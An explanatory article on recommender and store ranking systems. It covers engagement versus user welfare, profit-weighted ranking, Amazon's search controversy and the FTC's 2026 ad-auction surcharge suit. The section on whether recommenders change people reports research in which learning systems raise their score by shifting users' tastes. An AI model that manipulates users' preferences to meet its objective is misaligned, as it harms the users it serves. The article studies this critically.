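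Moreishness is not always bad, because content that appeals to impulse may also be better. If v rises with p, so that v = 3 + 2p, users do best at a moreishness of 0.5, for a net value of 5. A platform that maximises engagement would still raise moreishness to about 0.88, where net value is again zero.

### When engagement is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that if the most engaging content is not the best for users, then either it is more moreish than the best content, or it holds their interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and everything available has roughly the same value, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result possible.

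The model applies only loosely to stores, because it concerns time spent, not purchases. Someone searching for a replacement kettle is unlikely to browse compulsively. But the products in a store are rarely of equal value, and the thin mat in the earlier example could sell well simply because buyers misjudged it. A shopping app's home feed, which people may browse with nothing particular in mind, is closer to what the model describes.

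An extension of the model covers pages that offer several items at once, as stores do. The user looks through the previews in random order and takes the first one that appeals to the impulsive self. The reflective self chooses only if none does. If each preview has a 10% chance of appealing to the impulsive self, the impulsive self makes the choice 10% of the time on a page with one preview and 65% of the time on a page with ten. A longer page also gives the reflective self more to choose from, so a short page is not necessarily better. Setting the number of items to maximize engagement tends to give users more options than is best for them, though Kleinberg and colleagues found an exception.

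### Temptation and regret

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every item two scores for each user. Enrichment is the value the user gets from it, and temptation is its immediate appeal. When choosing, the user picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

A rating afterwards also mixes enrichment and temptation, but Anwar and colleagues assume that it gives enrichment more weight, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. They have films and videos in mind, though the arithmetic works for apps too. In this invented example, enrichment has a weight of 0.3 in choices and 0.8 in ratings:

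| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language course | 8 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Puzzle game | 3 | 7 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Scrolling through social media | 1 | 7 | 5.2 | 2.2 |

A store that learns from choices will recommend the puzzle game, while one that learns from ratings will recommend the language course. The ratings rank the two correctly, but following them can still leave the user worse off. A user shown only the course goes back to scrolling and gets an enrichment of 1, while a user shown the game plays it and gets 3. One of the researchers made a similar mistake on their own. Their first DVD order from Netflix was the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*, which they returned unwatched four months later.

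The best outcome in the example would be a more tempting course. With a temptation of 5, its choice score would be 5.9, higher than both alternatives. Anwar and colleagues cite Luis von Ahn, who created the language app Duolingo and has spoken about making learning as addictive as social media. So an app with a high rate of installs or daily use may be wasting people's time or keeping them studying.

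Their proposed recommender chooses items by how much enrichment users will probably get, given what they might do instead. It beat systems that ignored temptation in simulations and on data from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. A trial with live users would be stronger evidence, because the simulations assume the same model of temptation as the recommender.

Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, suggest that a system should sometimes recommend nothing. They offer two possible rules. One allows a recommendation only if the user will probably gain from it overall. The other allows it only if the expected regret is small, where:

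regret = value of the best available option − value of the recommended option

The two rules give different answers for the three sleeping mats from the first section. After subtracting the price and $2 of effort, the plain mat leaves its buyer $18 better off, the expensive one $3 better off and the thin one $12 worse off. The expensive mat passes the first rule, but its regret is $15, so a strict version of the second would rule it out. The thin mat fails the first rule and has a regret of $30. To apply either rule, the store needs an estimate of what each mat is worth to the buyer, which purchase records alone do not provide.

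The best experimental evidence that people's choices differ from their wishes comes from social media. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a randomised experiment on Twitter, whose ranking favoured tweets that people were likely to engage with. Compared with a chronological feed, the ranking showed users more emotionally charged tweets hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it picked. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the hostile content, but may have shown them more of what they already agreed with.

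A method from *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) would be easy to adapt to shopping. Young adults had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and interact with them as they normally would. They also divided a budget of coins among types of post, giving more to the types they wanted to see more often. The researchers recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that category one coin or none. Shoppers could do the same with a mock home page, although their choices would be more informative if they were spending real money.

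### The claim that recommenders change people

Many AI researchers see recommenders as an early and widespread example of a general problem, which is that a more capable system gets better at achieving its objective whether or not people benefit. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay from the effective altruism community, proposes ways to make recommenders "more aligned", such as learning from higher-quality human feedback.

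Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in his book *Human Compatible* that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks does best by changing users' preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. He said on a World Economic Forum podcast that such an algorithm sends people a chain of content that "turns them into somebody else" who will click more. He thought the companies had not intended this. He also said that his claim rested on mathematical models and that the evidence was suggestive but not conclusive, partly because the companies keep their data private.

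The argument depends on how far ahead the algorithm optimises. Suppose a feed will show a user 100 games. The user clicks on 30% of puzzle games and 20% of slot-machine games, but after seeing ten slot-machine games develops a taste for them and clicks on 50%. A model that maximises the next click isn't rewarded for changing the user's taste, so it shows only puzzle games and gets 30 clicks. A model trained to maximise total clicks is rewarded for it, and can learn to show only slot-machine games, which get 2 clicks from the first ten and 45 from the other 90, or 47 in total.

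Carroll and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, tested recommenders on simulated users whose tastes shift with what they see (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, 2022). One recommender, trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results over time, drove users' tastes towards a single point. A recommender that looked only at the next choice also shifted tastes in that direction, but less.

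To judge these shifts, Carroll and colleagues estimated how tastes would have drifted if users had seen random items. They then estimated how much users with those undisturbed tastes would have liked what each recommender led people to choose. On this measure, the reinforcement-learning system did 35% worse than the next-choice system, which did 40% worse than a version with a penalty for shifting tastes. This shows that the incentive Russell describes can exist and that an ordinary learning method can find it. But the simulated users were designed to be malleable, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the extent of such manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured".

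In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, zdgroff doubted that existing systems could do this, because changing people is hard and would probably gain very little compared with showing them what they already like to click on. Another contributor, reallyeli, gave a simpler explanation for extreme political content, which was that people click on it, so the algorithm shows them more, and they become more extreme as a result. In the games example, if the user had clicked on 35% of slot-machine games from the start, the next-click model would have shown those games immediately and changed the user just as much.

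If the cause is long-range optimisation, a company can avoid the problem by training its models to optimise only for the next action. If reallyeli is right, that would change little, and the company would have to change what it counts as success.

### How far this applies to stores

Store rankers mostly lack the direct incentive that Russell describes. Google Play's model, Apple's ranker and Shopify's SID-LLM learn from individual actions such as clicks and installs, and their training does not reward them for making a person easier to sell to later. This could change, as Carroll and colleagues describe training for long-term engagement as a growing trend, and a contributor to the forum discussion pointed out that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications.

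An incentive can also come from the process that adjusts or selects a model. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how a model learns according to how well it performs. In a toy version of content recommendation, strong meta-learners improved their results by changing their users. A/B testing resembles this outer process. A company that compares models for several weeks and keeps the one with the most purchases could favour a model that makes people buy more readily, even if every candidate predicts only the next click. It is unknown whether this happens in any store, and the effect would have to appear within the few weeks that most tests last.

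Price is another reason to expect less trouble in stores than in media. Buyers have more reason to stop and think because a careless purchase wastes money, while a careless click wastes a few seconds. Uğurel and Yabe note that shoppers can often return goods for a refund, whereas someone who crosses town for a disappointing meal cannot recover the time. These are good reasons to trust a purchase more than a click, but they apply least to cheap goods, which people seldom bother to return, and to free apps. A user can delete a free app without the store's ranker recording it, and some apps make money later from the impulses that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. Those researchers also cite studies of inconsistent preferences in grocery shopping, where people pay for everything they take home.

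Some evidence suggests that recommendations can change what shoppers want, including the experiments mentioned earlier in which false ratings made people willing to pay more. But researchers chose those ratings, and no algorithm had learned to inflate them. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) reports mixed evidence about the larger effects that people attribute to recommenders on social media, which researchers often define differently.

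A large field experiment found evidence of a more modest kind of feedback. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) examined an online platform's temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what people did on the platform, the recommender learned from the new behaviour, and people's feeds and engagement remained different after the campaign ended. The platform also became more engaging, which was not the campaign's purpose. The pattern of changes across users and types of content suggested that the recommender's learning, and not only persuasion or novelty, caused them. A store's holiday sale could have a similar effect, since a ranker trained on purchases would also learn from gifts bought for other people.

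## Adding profit to the ranking

A model trained on purchases counts every sale as equally good, although a store may earn $1 on one product and $20 on another. A store can make its ranking reflect this difference in several ways, some of which don't appear in the ranking formula.

### A weight on margin

One of the oldest methods is to multiply the chance that a shopper will buy an item by the store's profit on the sale. The result is the profit the store can expect each time it shows the item. A store can weaken or strengthen the effect of margin with an exponent:

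ranking score = p × m^λ

Here p is the probability of a purchase, m is the margin (the store's profit on one sale) and λ is the weight on margin. The store ranks by probability alone if λ is 0 and by expected profit if λ is 1.

In a hypothetical example, item A sells more often and is the better buy, while item B earns the store twice as much per sale.

| Item | p | m | Surplus to a buyer | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.3 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 |
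|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | $4 | $6 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| B | 0.04 | $8 | $3 | 0.040 | 0.075 | 0.113 | 0.320 |

B overtakes A when 0.04 × 8^λ is greater than 0.05 × 4^λ. Dividing both sides by 0.04 × 4^λ gives 2^λ > 1.25, so B ranks above A once λ exceeds about 0.32. The store's expected profit per showing then rises by 12 cents, from $0.20 to $0.32, and expected consumer surplus falls by 18 cents, from $0.30 to $0.12.

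A weight of 0.3 leaves this pair's order unchanged, but a weight of 0.35 puts B first. The switching point depends on how close the two probabilities are. If B's probability were 0.049, a weight of 0.03 would be enough to put it first. A large catalogue has many near-ties, so even a small weight can rearrange a lot of pages.

Breaking ties by margin is sometimes harmless. If a store sells two equally good phone chargers at the same price and pays its supplier less for one of them, shoppers lose nothing when the store promotes that one. But two products can be equally likely to sell even when one leaves its buyers much worse off, as with the handsome but thin mat, and the store can't tell from purchase records which kind of tie it is breaking.

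### Re-ranking, limits and training

Many stores would not want to rebuild their model to include margin. They can instead reorder the list it already produces to account for margin. *Economic Recommender Systems* (De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach, 2023) reviews 135 papers on recommenders that use prices or profits, and many of the profit-based methods it describes work this way.

Most researchers add a limit, so that a large margin cannot lift an unsuitable product to the top. One version picks the most profitable items among those the customer can afford and is likely enough to buy. A minimum purchase probability of 0.045 would prevent item B from ever appearing above A, whatever its margin, but a minimum of 0.035 would not. *Maximizing profit using recommender systems* (2009) instead keeps the adjusted recommendations similar to the customer's own ratings, on the assumption that this will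 preserve trust. It calculates a profit gain of about 22%.

Engineers can also build margin into training, so that the model learns to prefer profitable items. Shopee's weighting of purchases by sales value, described earlier, is a similar method. De Biasio, Jannach and Navarin (2024), in *Model-based approaches to profit-aware recommendation*, did this for several common types of model, including matrix factorisation. On three sets of shopping data, their models balanced profit and relevance about as well as re-ranking did, or better, and produced recommendations faster. However, the effect of margin is harder to check, because a model trained on it produces only one list. A company that re-ranks still has the original list and can count the positions that margin changed.

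A cruder method is to remove unprofitable items before ranking begins. De Biasio and colleagues found no published research on this method, though they suspected that companies might use it. Netflix apparently used it when it rented DVDs by post. According to *Recommended for You* (Hosanagar, Krishnan and Ma, 2008), the company's recommender had a filter to avoid suggesting new releases, which were in high demand and expensive to stock. Subscribers would have seen older films that probably suited them, with no sign that a better match had been left out.

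Using economic information does not always work against the shopper. *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Adomavicius, 2017) reports that at an online fashion retailer, recommending items priced close to those the customer had just viewed more than doubled the rate at which recommendations led to purchases. Someone looking at $30 shirts probably doesn't want a $200 one. Some methods consider both profit and price, and make up for the relevance lost by favoring profitable items by matching the customer's usual prices more closely.

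### What simulations and live tests have found

Jannach and Adomavicius also estimated how much a store could gain from re-ranking. They took the MovieLens film ratings and gave each film a random profit between $0 and $4, with an average of $2. A matrix factorisation model predicted each user's ratings. They then re-ranked the films so that each user's top ten favoured the most profitable ones with a predicted rating above a set minimum.

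Assuming every user bought one film from the list, a minimum of about 4.5 stars raised the average profit from $2 to $3 with very little loss of accuracy. Lowering the minimum to 4 raised profit by more than 80%, and accuracy fell by less than 10%.

Jannach and Adomavicius also simulated shoppers who could decline everything on a list, as real shoppers can, and whose chance of buying fell steeply as the predicted rating fell. Profit was highest when the store recommended only items with a predicted rating of at least about 4.5. With a lower minimum, the store lost more from missed sales than it gained from better margins. This suggests that a store has a selfish reason to limit its bias toward profitable items, even if customers never come back. But recommending purely by predicted rating earned only $1.30 per user, less than any of the profit-based settings they tried, so the most profitable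 amount of bias was well above zero.

Assigning profits at random probably makes the trade-off look easier than it is, because almost every user then has some well-liked films with high margins. In a real store, an item's margin is often high because its price is high, and a higher price directly reduces the buyer's surplus. The simulation has no prices, so it leaves out this loss. Researchers often have to invent profits because companies keep theirs secret. Of the widely used public data sets that De Biasio and colleagues list, only one includes profits.

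Only 13 of the 135 papers report tests on live users or recruited participants, and only three of those give figures for profit. Most tests lasted less than three weeks. The reviewers compare the tests on clicks, conversions, sales value, revenue and profit, none of which shows whether shoppers ended up better off.

The largest of the three was an A/B test with a million users of the app store for Alibaba's operating system, AliOS. Suppliers can pay for promotion in the store. Over two weeks, the new ranking raised profit by 32% and lowered the conversion rate by 6%. This matches the example of items A and B, where the store sells less often but earns more per sale. If the number of clicks stayed the same, profit per conversion rose by about 40%. Some users who no longer found an app they wanted may have gone without one, but the published figures don't show whether they did.

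### Does repeat custom keep stores honest?

The usual reply to concerns about biased rankings, as described in the first section, is that customers who get poor suggestions lose trust and buy less. Hosanagar, Krishnan and Ma built a mathematical model to find out when this is enough to restrain a store.

In their model, a store sells to the same customer again and again. The customer either trusts the recommendations or doesn't, and a recommendation has more influence on someone who trusts it. A trusting customer who does not buy the recommended product loses trust. A distrustful customer who does buy it regains trust. If w₁ and w₂ measure how attractive two products are, the chance of buying product 1 is:

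w₁ ÷ (1 + w₁ + w₂)

The 1 represents buying nothing. Recommending a product multiplies its w by some factor, which is larger if the customer trusts the store.

Suppose a relevant product has an attractiveness of 1 and a margin of $4, while a less relevant one has an attractiveness of 0.5 and a margin of $8. A recommendation multiplies attractiveness by 6 if the customer trusts the store and by 1.5 otherwise. These figures are invented to illustrate their model. If the store recommends the high-margin product to a trusting customer, that product's attractiveness rises to 3 while the relevant one's stays at 1. The customer buys the high-margin product 60% of the time and the relevant one 20% of the time, for an expected profit of $5.60. Recommending the relevant product would earn only $3.73, but it would keep the customer's trust 80% of the time instead of 60%.

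With a distrustful customer, recommending the high-margin product still earns slightly more today than recommending the relevant one, $3.64 against $3.33. But recommending the relevant product has a 50% chance of restoring trust, compared with 27% for the high-margin product. The table shows the total profit from a customer who starts out trusting the store, if the store values each period's profit at 90% of the previous period's.

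| Recommended to a trusting customer | Recommended to a distrustful customer | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant product | Relevant product | $36.3 |
| Relevant product | High-margin product | $37.0 |
| High-margin product | Relevant product | $47.0 |
| High-margin product | High-margin product | $46.0 |

The best policy for the store is to use up customers' trust while it has it and then rebuild it, which Hosanagar and colleagues call "harvesting". The need for repeat business restrains the store here only after it has disappointed the customer. Always recommending the relevant product is best for customers but earns the store the least.

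Repeat custom matters more when the products' margins are similar. With the same figures, a store that cared only about today's sale would recommend the less relevant product to trusting customers if its margin were above $4.50. A store that also cared about future trust would do so only if the margin were above about $4.83. Concern for reputation therefore leads the store to recommend the more relevant product only in the narrow range between those two margins. The range would be wider if trust made more difference to sales, or if disappointed customers left altogether, which they never do in this model.

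Hosanagar and colleagues prove several of these results in general. If margins are close enough, recommending the most relevant product is best for the store too, whether or not customers trust it. If one margin is much higher, the store should recommend that product to customers who trust it. It should try to win back customers who have lost trust only if it values future profit enough and trust makes its recommendations sufficiently more persuasive. Otherwise, it should keep recommending the high-margin product to them. For a range of margins just above the switching point, the store gains less than its customers lose, as with items A and B.

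The model assumes that customers can judge a product before they buy it, so that a purchase means they are satisfied. Economists call such products search goods. A plain white T-shirt comes close, but a sleeping mat is an experience good, because buyers can judge its quality only by using it. In the model, someone who buys the thin mat is satisfied, and the store's reputation rises. In reality, the store's reputation suffers only after the buyer has used the mat, and only if they blame the store rather than the manufacturer.

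In *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems*, Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach (2022) simulated many customers whose trust changes with the quality of the store's recommendations. Customers put up with worse recommendations for a while, but a strategy that pursued only profit eventually lost their trust, and balanced strategies did better. As with the other simulations, the result depends on how quickly the researchers let trust decline.

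### A test of margin and trust

Hosanagar later helped to test a profit-based recommender on real customers. *Incorporating Profit Margins into Recommender Systems* (Panniello, Gorgoglione and colleagues, 2014) describes a randomised experiment in which a company emailed its customers newsletters containing recommendations. Some customers got recommendations from an ordinary content-based system, which matches product features to the customer's tastes, and others from a system that also factored in profit margins. Like Hosanagar's model, the second system favoured profitable products when the customer's trust was high and relevant ones when trust was low.

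The nine-week experiment involved 260 people. The profit-based group generated €832 in revenue and the content-based group €428. De Biasio and colleagues calculate from the published results that profit was 137% higher. Customers kept using the recommendations and buying at about the same rate in both groups, and a final survey found no significant difference in trust. People trusted the recommendations more when they were accurate and varied.

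The sums are so small that a few large purchases could account for much of the difference. The researchers also had to guess at some purchases, because the company had sales outside its website that they could not link to participants. They counted an item as bought if someone clicked for more details and then rated it highly. A survey of at most 260 people could also easily miss a moderate loss of trust. The published version of the study, *The impact of profit incentives on the relevance of online recommendations* (Panniello, Hill and Gorgoglione, 2016), concludes more firmly that balancing accuracy and profit "does not affect" people's trust.

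If they are right, a system that uses margin cautiously and backs off when trust falls may do customers little harm. The result is less reassuring about relying on repeat custom as a safeguard, because customers can punish only the bias they notice. These customers apparently noticed none in nine weeks, which is a long test for this field.

### The economics of a biased intermediary

Economists had studied similar problems in other businesses that stand between buyers and sellers. A shopping centre may put its most popular shops far from the entrance so that visitors walk past the others. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) calls this search diversion, where an intermediary gets consumers to search more than they would like.

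The most obvious motive for steering shoppers is to earn more revenue per visit. Suppose a platform has 100 visitors and earns $0.50 from each. Steering them past more profitable products raises this to $0.60 but drives ten visitors away, so total revenue still rises from $50 to $54. Hagiu and Jullien find two other motives. Steering can even out profits between shops, which matters when the platform needs them all to join, and it can influence the prices shops set.

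*Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013) shows that platforms have weaker incentives to divert consumers when they charge them for access. If each visitor in the example also paid $2 to enter, diversion would cut revenue from $250 to $234, because each lost visitor would also mean a lost fee. On this theory, a shop with a membership fee should rank products more honestly than a free one, other things being equal.

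So far the products and their prices have stayed fixed, but sellers respond to a ranking. De Cornière and Taylor (2019) argue in *A model of biased intermediation* that the effect of bias depends on how the favoured seller responds. Payoffs conflict when a change that earns the seller more from each customer makes the customer worse off, as a higher price does. The favoured seller then offers a worse deal than it would without the bias, and consumers lose. Payoffs are congruent when such a change benefits both seller and customer. For example, a game developer who earns more from people who enjoy the game has a good reason to improve it if the store sends more players. The favoured seller then offers a better deal than its rival, and consumers can be better off than with an unbiased ranking.

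Adding a weight on margin mostly sets the seller's interests against the buyer's. It rewards a wider gap between price and cost, and the quickest way to widen that gap is to raise the price, a danger De Biasio and colleagues mention in their review. A seller could also widen it by cutting costs, which need not hurt anyone.

Doing the opposite and rewarding low prices can backfire, as *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (Li, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows. Etsy introduced a similar reward in October 2024, when it began giving priority in search to eligible American listings with postage under $6.

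In their model, each product has a score, and shoppers are more likely to look next at a product with a higher score. Looking takes effort, so a shopper continues only while the expected gain from one more look is worth more than the effort. If a look takes $1 worth of effort and the next product has a 30% chance of being $5 better than the current one, the expected gain is $1.50, so the shopper continues. If the chance falls to 10%, the expected gain is $0.50, and the shopper settles for the current product.

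When all products are alike, a ranking that rewards low prices more strongly lowers prices. When products differ, it also moves visits away from more expensive products that offer better service or a better chance of a good match. Shoppers then expect to gain less from looking further, so they more readily accept what they have already found, and sellers can charge them more. Each seller also has a stronger reason to cut its price to get visits, but the loss of good alternatives can outweigh this and raise every price in the market.

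Rewarding quality can lower the price of every product and still raise the average price paid. Suppose half of all buyers choose a $20 kettle and half a better $40 one, so the average price paid is $30. After the platform starts to favour quality, competition brings the prices down to $19 and $38, but 80% of buyers now choose the better kettle, so the average rises to $34.20. Li and colleagues prove that this can happen while consumers gain. An investigator who saw only the average could easily conclude that the platform was steering people to expensive goods.

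They also ask which weights a platform would choose if it earned a commission and advertising fees and perhaps cared about consumers too. In a version of the model with two types of product, the platform never does best by rewarding both quality and low prices. It could always earn more, without leaving shoppers worse off, by weakening the reward for low prices and adjusting the reward for quality. So even a platform that cares about consumers might do little to reward low prices. Real platforms, including Amazon, say they consider both price and quality, so either the model leaves out something important or those platforms have not chosen the weights that would suit them best.

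### The dispute over Amazon's search ranking

The best-known public argument about profit in a ranking began on 16 September 2019, when The Wall Street Journal published *Amazon Changed Search Algorithm in Ways That Boost Its Own Products*. The article reported that Amazon had adjusted its product search late in 2018 to boost items that were more profitable for the company. Unnamed sources who had worked on the project or knew of it described a dispute of several years between Amazon's retail executives in Seattle and its search team in California, known as A9. "The search engine should look for relevant items, not for more profitable items," one person said. Members of the search team thought the change violated the company's principle of doing what is best for the customer.

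The ranking already weighed more than 100 variables, such as delivery speed, customer ratings and recent sales. By this account, retail executives wanted to add "contribution profit", what remains of a product's price after costs such as shipping and advertising. Amazon's lawyers rejected the idea, citing the €2.42 billion fine that the European Commission had imposed on Google in 2017 for favouring its own comparison-shopping service in search results.

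The executives then turned to the A/B tests that decide which variables Amazon adds to the ranking. These tests ran for weeks, and engineers had judged the results by measures such as the number of items sold and the value of orders. Profitability now appeared beside these measures on the results page, which staff called the dashboard. A variable still had to improve the other measures, but a review committee sent engineers back when their proposals scored lower on profitability. One person said that variables added this way became "proxies" for profit, and that an outside observer might not be able to tell.

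Amazon denied the central claim. A spokeswoman, Angie Newman, said that the company had "not changed the criteria we use to rank search results to include profitability". She said Amazon had considered long-term profitability for many years and looked at it along with other measures when testing new features, "as any rational store would", but never based a decision on it alone. As an example, Amazon said it had recently made items available for same-day delivery easier to find, even though this reduced profit. After the story appeared, Amazon told The Verge that "The Wall Street Journal has it wrong", according to the marketing service WARC.

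Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a ranking criterion. Amazon and the newspaper's sources agree that the company looked at profitability when it tested changes to search. They disagree about whether this was new and whether a poor profitability result could stop a change. Amazon's statement could be literally true even if the sources were right, because they said profitability was used to decide which variables could enter the ranking formula, not that it was a variable in the formula.

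Such a filter can have much the same effect as a weight on margin. Suppose engineers test two new variables, one based on how close an item is to the customer and the other on how detailed its description is. Both raise sales by 0.2%, but only closeness raises profit, because nearby items cost less to deliver. A committee that wants higher sales and higher profit will approve only that one. Shoppers may well like the change, since their parcels arrive sooner. After many such decisions, though, the ranking will favour profitable items over equally popular but less profitable ones, and no single variable will account for this.

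The Wall Street Journal acknowledged that the new variables could be good for customers in their own right, and that the change might help other companies' products as well as Amazon's. Its sources did not know how much Amazon's own brands had gained. They declined to identify the new variables, and Amazon would not discuss how the algorithm worked, so nobody outside the company could measure how the change affected shoppers' results. An investigator might find nothing about profit in a complete list of the ranking variables, because the evidence would be in the records of the proposals that the committee turned down.

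## Paid placement among the results

A store can also make money from a ranking by selling places in it. A sponsored result is an item whose seller pays for the position or for clicks on it, and it usually looks much like the unpaid results around it. Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Faces Billions in Penalties From Potential FTC Ad Suit* (2026). That total includes video and display advertising, but Retail Dive reports that search ads bring in most of it. Apple also sells places in App Store search.

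### How the auction works

On Amazon, an advertiser chooses keywords, a daily budget and the most it will pay for a click. It pays only when a shopper clicks. Each search starts a new auction, in which hundreds of thousands of ads may compete. Amazon says its software removes the less relevant ads until fewer than a thousand remain, then gives each a ranking score based on its relevance and bid. Relevance is a prediction, much like those of the scoring models described earlier, based on the search query, the content around the ad and how likely the shopper is to engage with the product.

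Amazon has not published its formula. The simplest version multiplies the two quantities:

ranking score = bid × relevance

Suppose one maker of sleeping mats bids $2.00 and its ad has a relevance of 0.05, meaning that 5% of the shoppers who see it will click. A second maker bids $3.00, but its ad has a relevance of only 0.03. The scores are 0.10 and 0.09, so the lower bid wins. In a generalized second-price auction, long the standard for search ads, the winner does not pay its own bid. It pays the least that would have kept it in front:

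price per click = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance = 0.09 ÷ 0.05 = $1.80

Some descriptions add a cent to the price so that the winner beats the runner-up instead of tying. At $1.80 per click, 100 showings of the ad bring the store five clicks and $9.00. The runner-up would have paid at most the same $9.00, for three clicks at $3.00 each. The score has the same form as purchase probability times margin in the previous section, with the advertiser's bid in place of the store's margin.

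In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the next-highest bid, an advertiser who gains $2.00 from each click has little reason to bid anything else. If the next-highest bid is $1.80, bidding $1.85 would leave the price at $1.80, and bidding $1.75 would lose the place. This holds only roughly when several places are for sale on one page. Second-price auctions became common because they are supposed to make honest bidding the rational choice, as The Next Web's *The FTC says Amazon charged advertisers the wrong price* explains. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the same advertiser would try $1.90, then $1.85, looking for the lowest bid that still won, a practice advertisers call bid shading.

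Sellers' profit margins affect the ranking through their bids, even if the store ignores its own margins. If one in ten people who click buy the product, a seller who earns $20 per sale can afford to bid up to $2.00 per click, while one who earns $8 can afford only 80 cents. Relevance only partly corrects for this, because an attractive mat may get many clicks even if it is thin.

### What a soft reserve does to the price

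An ordinary reserve price is a minimum that a bid has to meet before it can enter the auction. Amazon has one, which it calls the hard reserve, but it also uses a "soft reserve", its own estimate of what the place is worth. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports the government's allegation that Amazon applies the soft reserve after the auction has already produced a winner and a price. Only the winner's own bid limits it:

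final price = the larger of the auction price and the soft reserve, but never more than the winner's bid

The table applies this to the mat maker who bid $2.00.

| Soft reserve | Price per click | Store's income per 100 showings |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.80 | $9.00 |
| $1.95 | $1.95 | $9.75 |
| $2.10 | $2.00 (the full bid) | $10.00 |

A soft reserve of $1.95 raises the price by 15 cents, or about 8%. The shopper sees the same ad in the same place. If the soft reserve is higher than most bids, the auction works like a first-price auction, and an advertiser that bids $5.00 expecting to pay about $2.00 could pay the full $5.00.

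Amazon says it introduced soft reserves because its ads had become more relevant. By 2019, it was using machine-learning models of relevance across its store advertising, and it gave relevance increasing weight relative to the bid. Winning bids fell, and the company concluded that it was selling its best ad slots for less than they were worth.

A third mat maker shows how this could happen. It bids $1.00, and its ad has a relevance of 0.08. Under the simple formula it scores 0.08 and comes last. If the store squares relevance before multiplying, to give it more weight, the three scores become 0.0050, 0.0027 and 0.0064. The third ad now wins, at a price of 0.0050 ÷ 0.0064, or 78 cents a click. Eight clicks bring in $6.25, so the store has given up nearly a third of its $9.00 to show an ad that shoppers are more likely to want. A soft reserve of $1.00 or more would raise the income to $8.00.

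### The 2026 suit over surcharges

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, regards soft reserves as hidden surcharges. On 31 August 2026, the FTC (2026) announced that it and 22 states were suing Amazon in a federal court in Seattle. The FTC mainly accuses Amazon of deceiving advertisers by telling them for years that a winner would pay "one cent more than the next highest bidder" when this was no longer true. Morton reports in *FTC, 22 States Say Amazon Secretly Charged $20B+ In Ad Auction Surcharges* that training materials gave the example of three sellers bidding 75, 60 and 45 cents, with the winner paying about 61 cents.

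The alleged surcharges began in 2018 for one type of ad and in 2019 for Sponsored Products, the largest type. They affected more than a million advertisers, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Amazon for Deceptive Digital Advertising Sales* (2026) puts their total at over $20 billion. For Sponsored Products, the FTC alleges that advertisers paid their full bid 30% to 40% of the time in 2021, 70% in 2022 and about 80% in 2024. PPC Land, citing Amazon's internal reports, gives a figure of 4% for five weeks in autumn 2020. The rise may not have been steady, since the same kind of report showed 52% to 64% for five weeks in late 2023.

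An exchange in the complaint shows how the description could affect bids. In February 2024, an advertiser's chief executive asked the head of Amazon Ads whether a $5 bid would cost him $5 if his competitors were bidding between $1.50 and $2.00. He was told that the price generally depended on the next lowest bid. He wrote back that he had therefore bid $5 on every keyword.

The FTC also alleges that Amazon tested how much it could charge before advertisers reacted. According to Morton, the company extended a 2023 pricing experiment after seeing no significant change in bids or budgets, then made the higher surcharge limit permanent. Advertisers had little to react to because they saw average costs, not the price of each click. Amazon allegedly raised the limits most around Prime Day and Black Friday, when advertisers would expect higher prices anyway. PPC Land reports that in 2024 members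 of the auction team asked ChatGPT for alternatives to the word "surcharge" and chose "performance premium".

Further allegations became public in November 2026. They include the government's claim that Amazon raised ad auction prices by as much as 250% to bring in $87 million worldwide, according to Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*. The case is at an early stage, and the court has not decided whether any of the allegations are true.

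### Amazon's defence

Amazon acknowledges using soft reserves. It argues they are common in the industry, that no advertiser pays more than its bid, and that its main campaign tool has described the bid as a maximum since 2018. It says the outdated descriptions remained in a few materials it overlooked, including three training courses with 1,849 enrolments between them.

Amazon answers the charge of deception by arguing that advertisers respond to results, not to descriptions of auctions. Between 2019 and 2024, 80% of bid changes on Sponsored Products search ads that received clicks came within a day of an earlier change. If an advertiser lowers its bid whenever clicks cost too much, its beliefs about the rules matter less. But the alleged 2023 experiment suggests otherwise, since higher surcharges apparently produced no significant change in bids. According to the complaint, Amazon also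 buys ads elsewhere, and it began shading its bids immediately when a large advertising exchange switched to first-price auctions, so the declared rules mattered to at least one advertiser.

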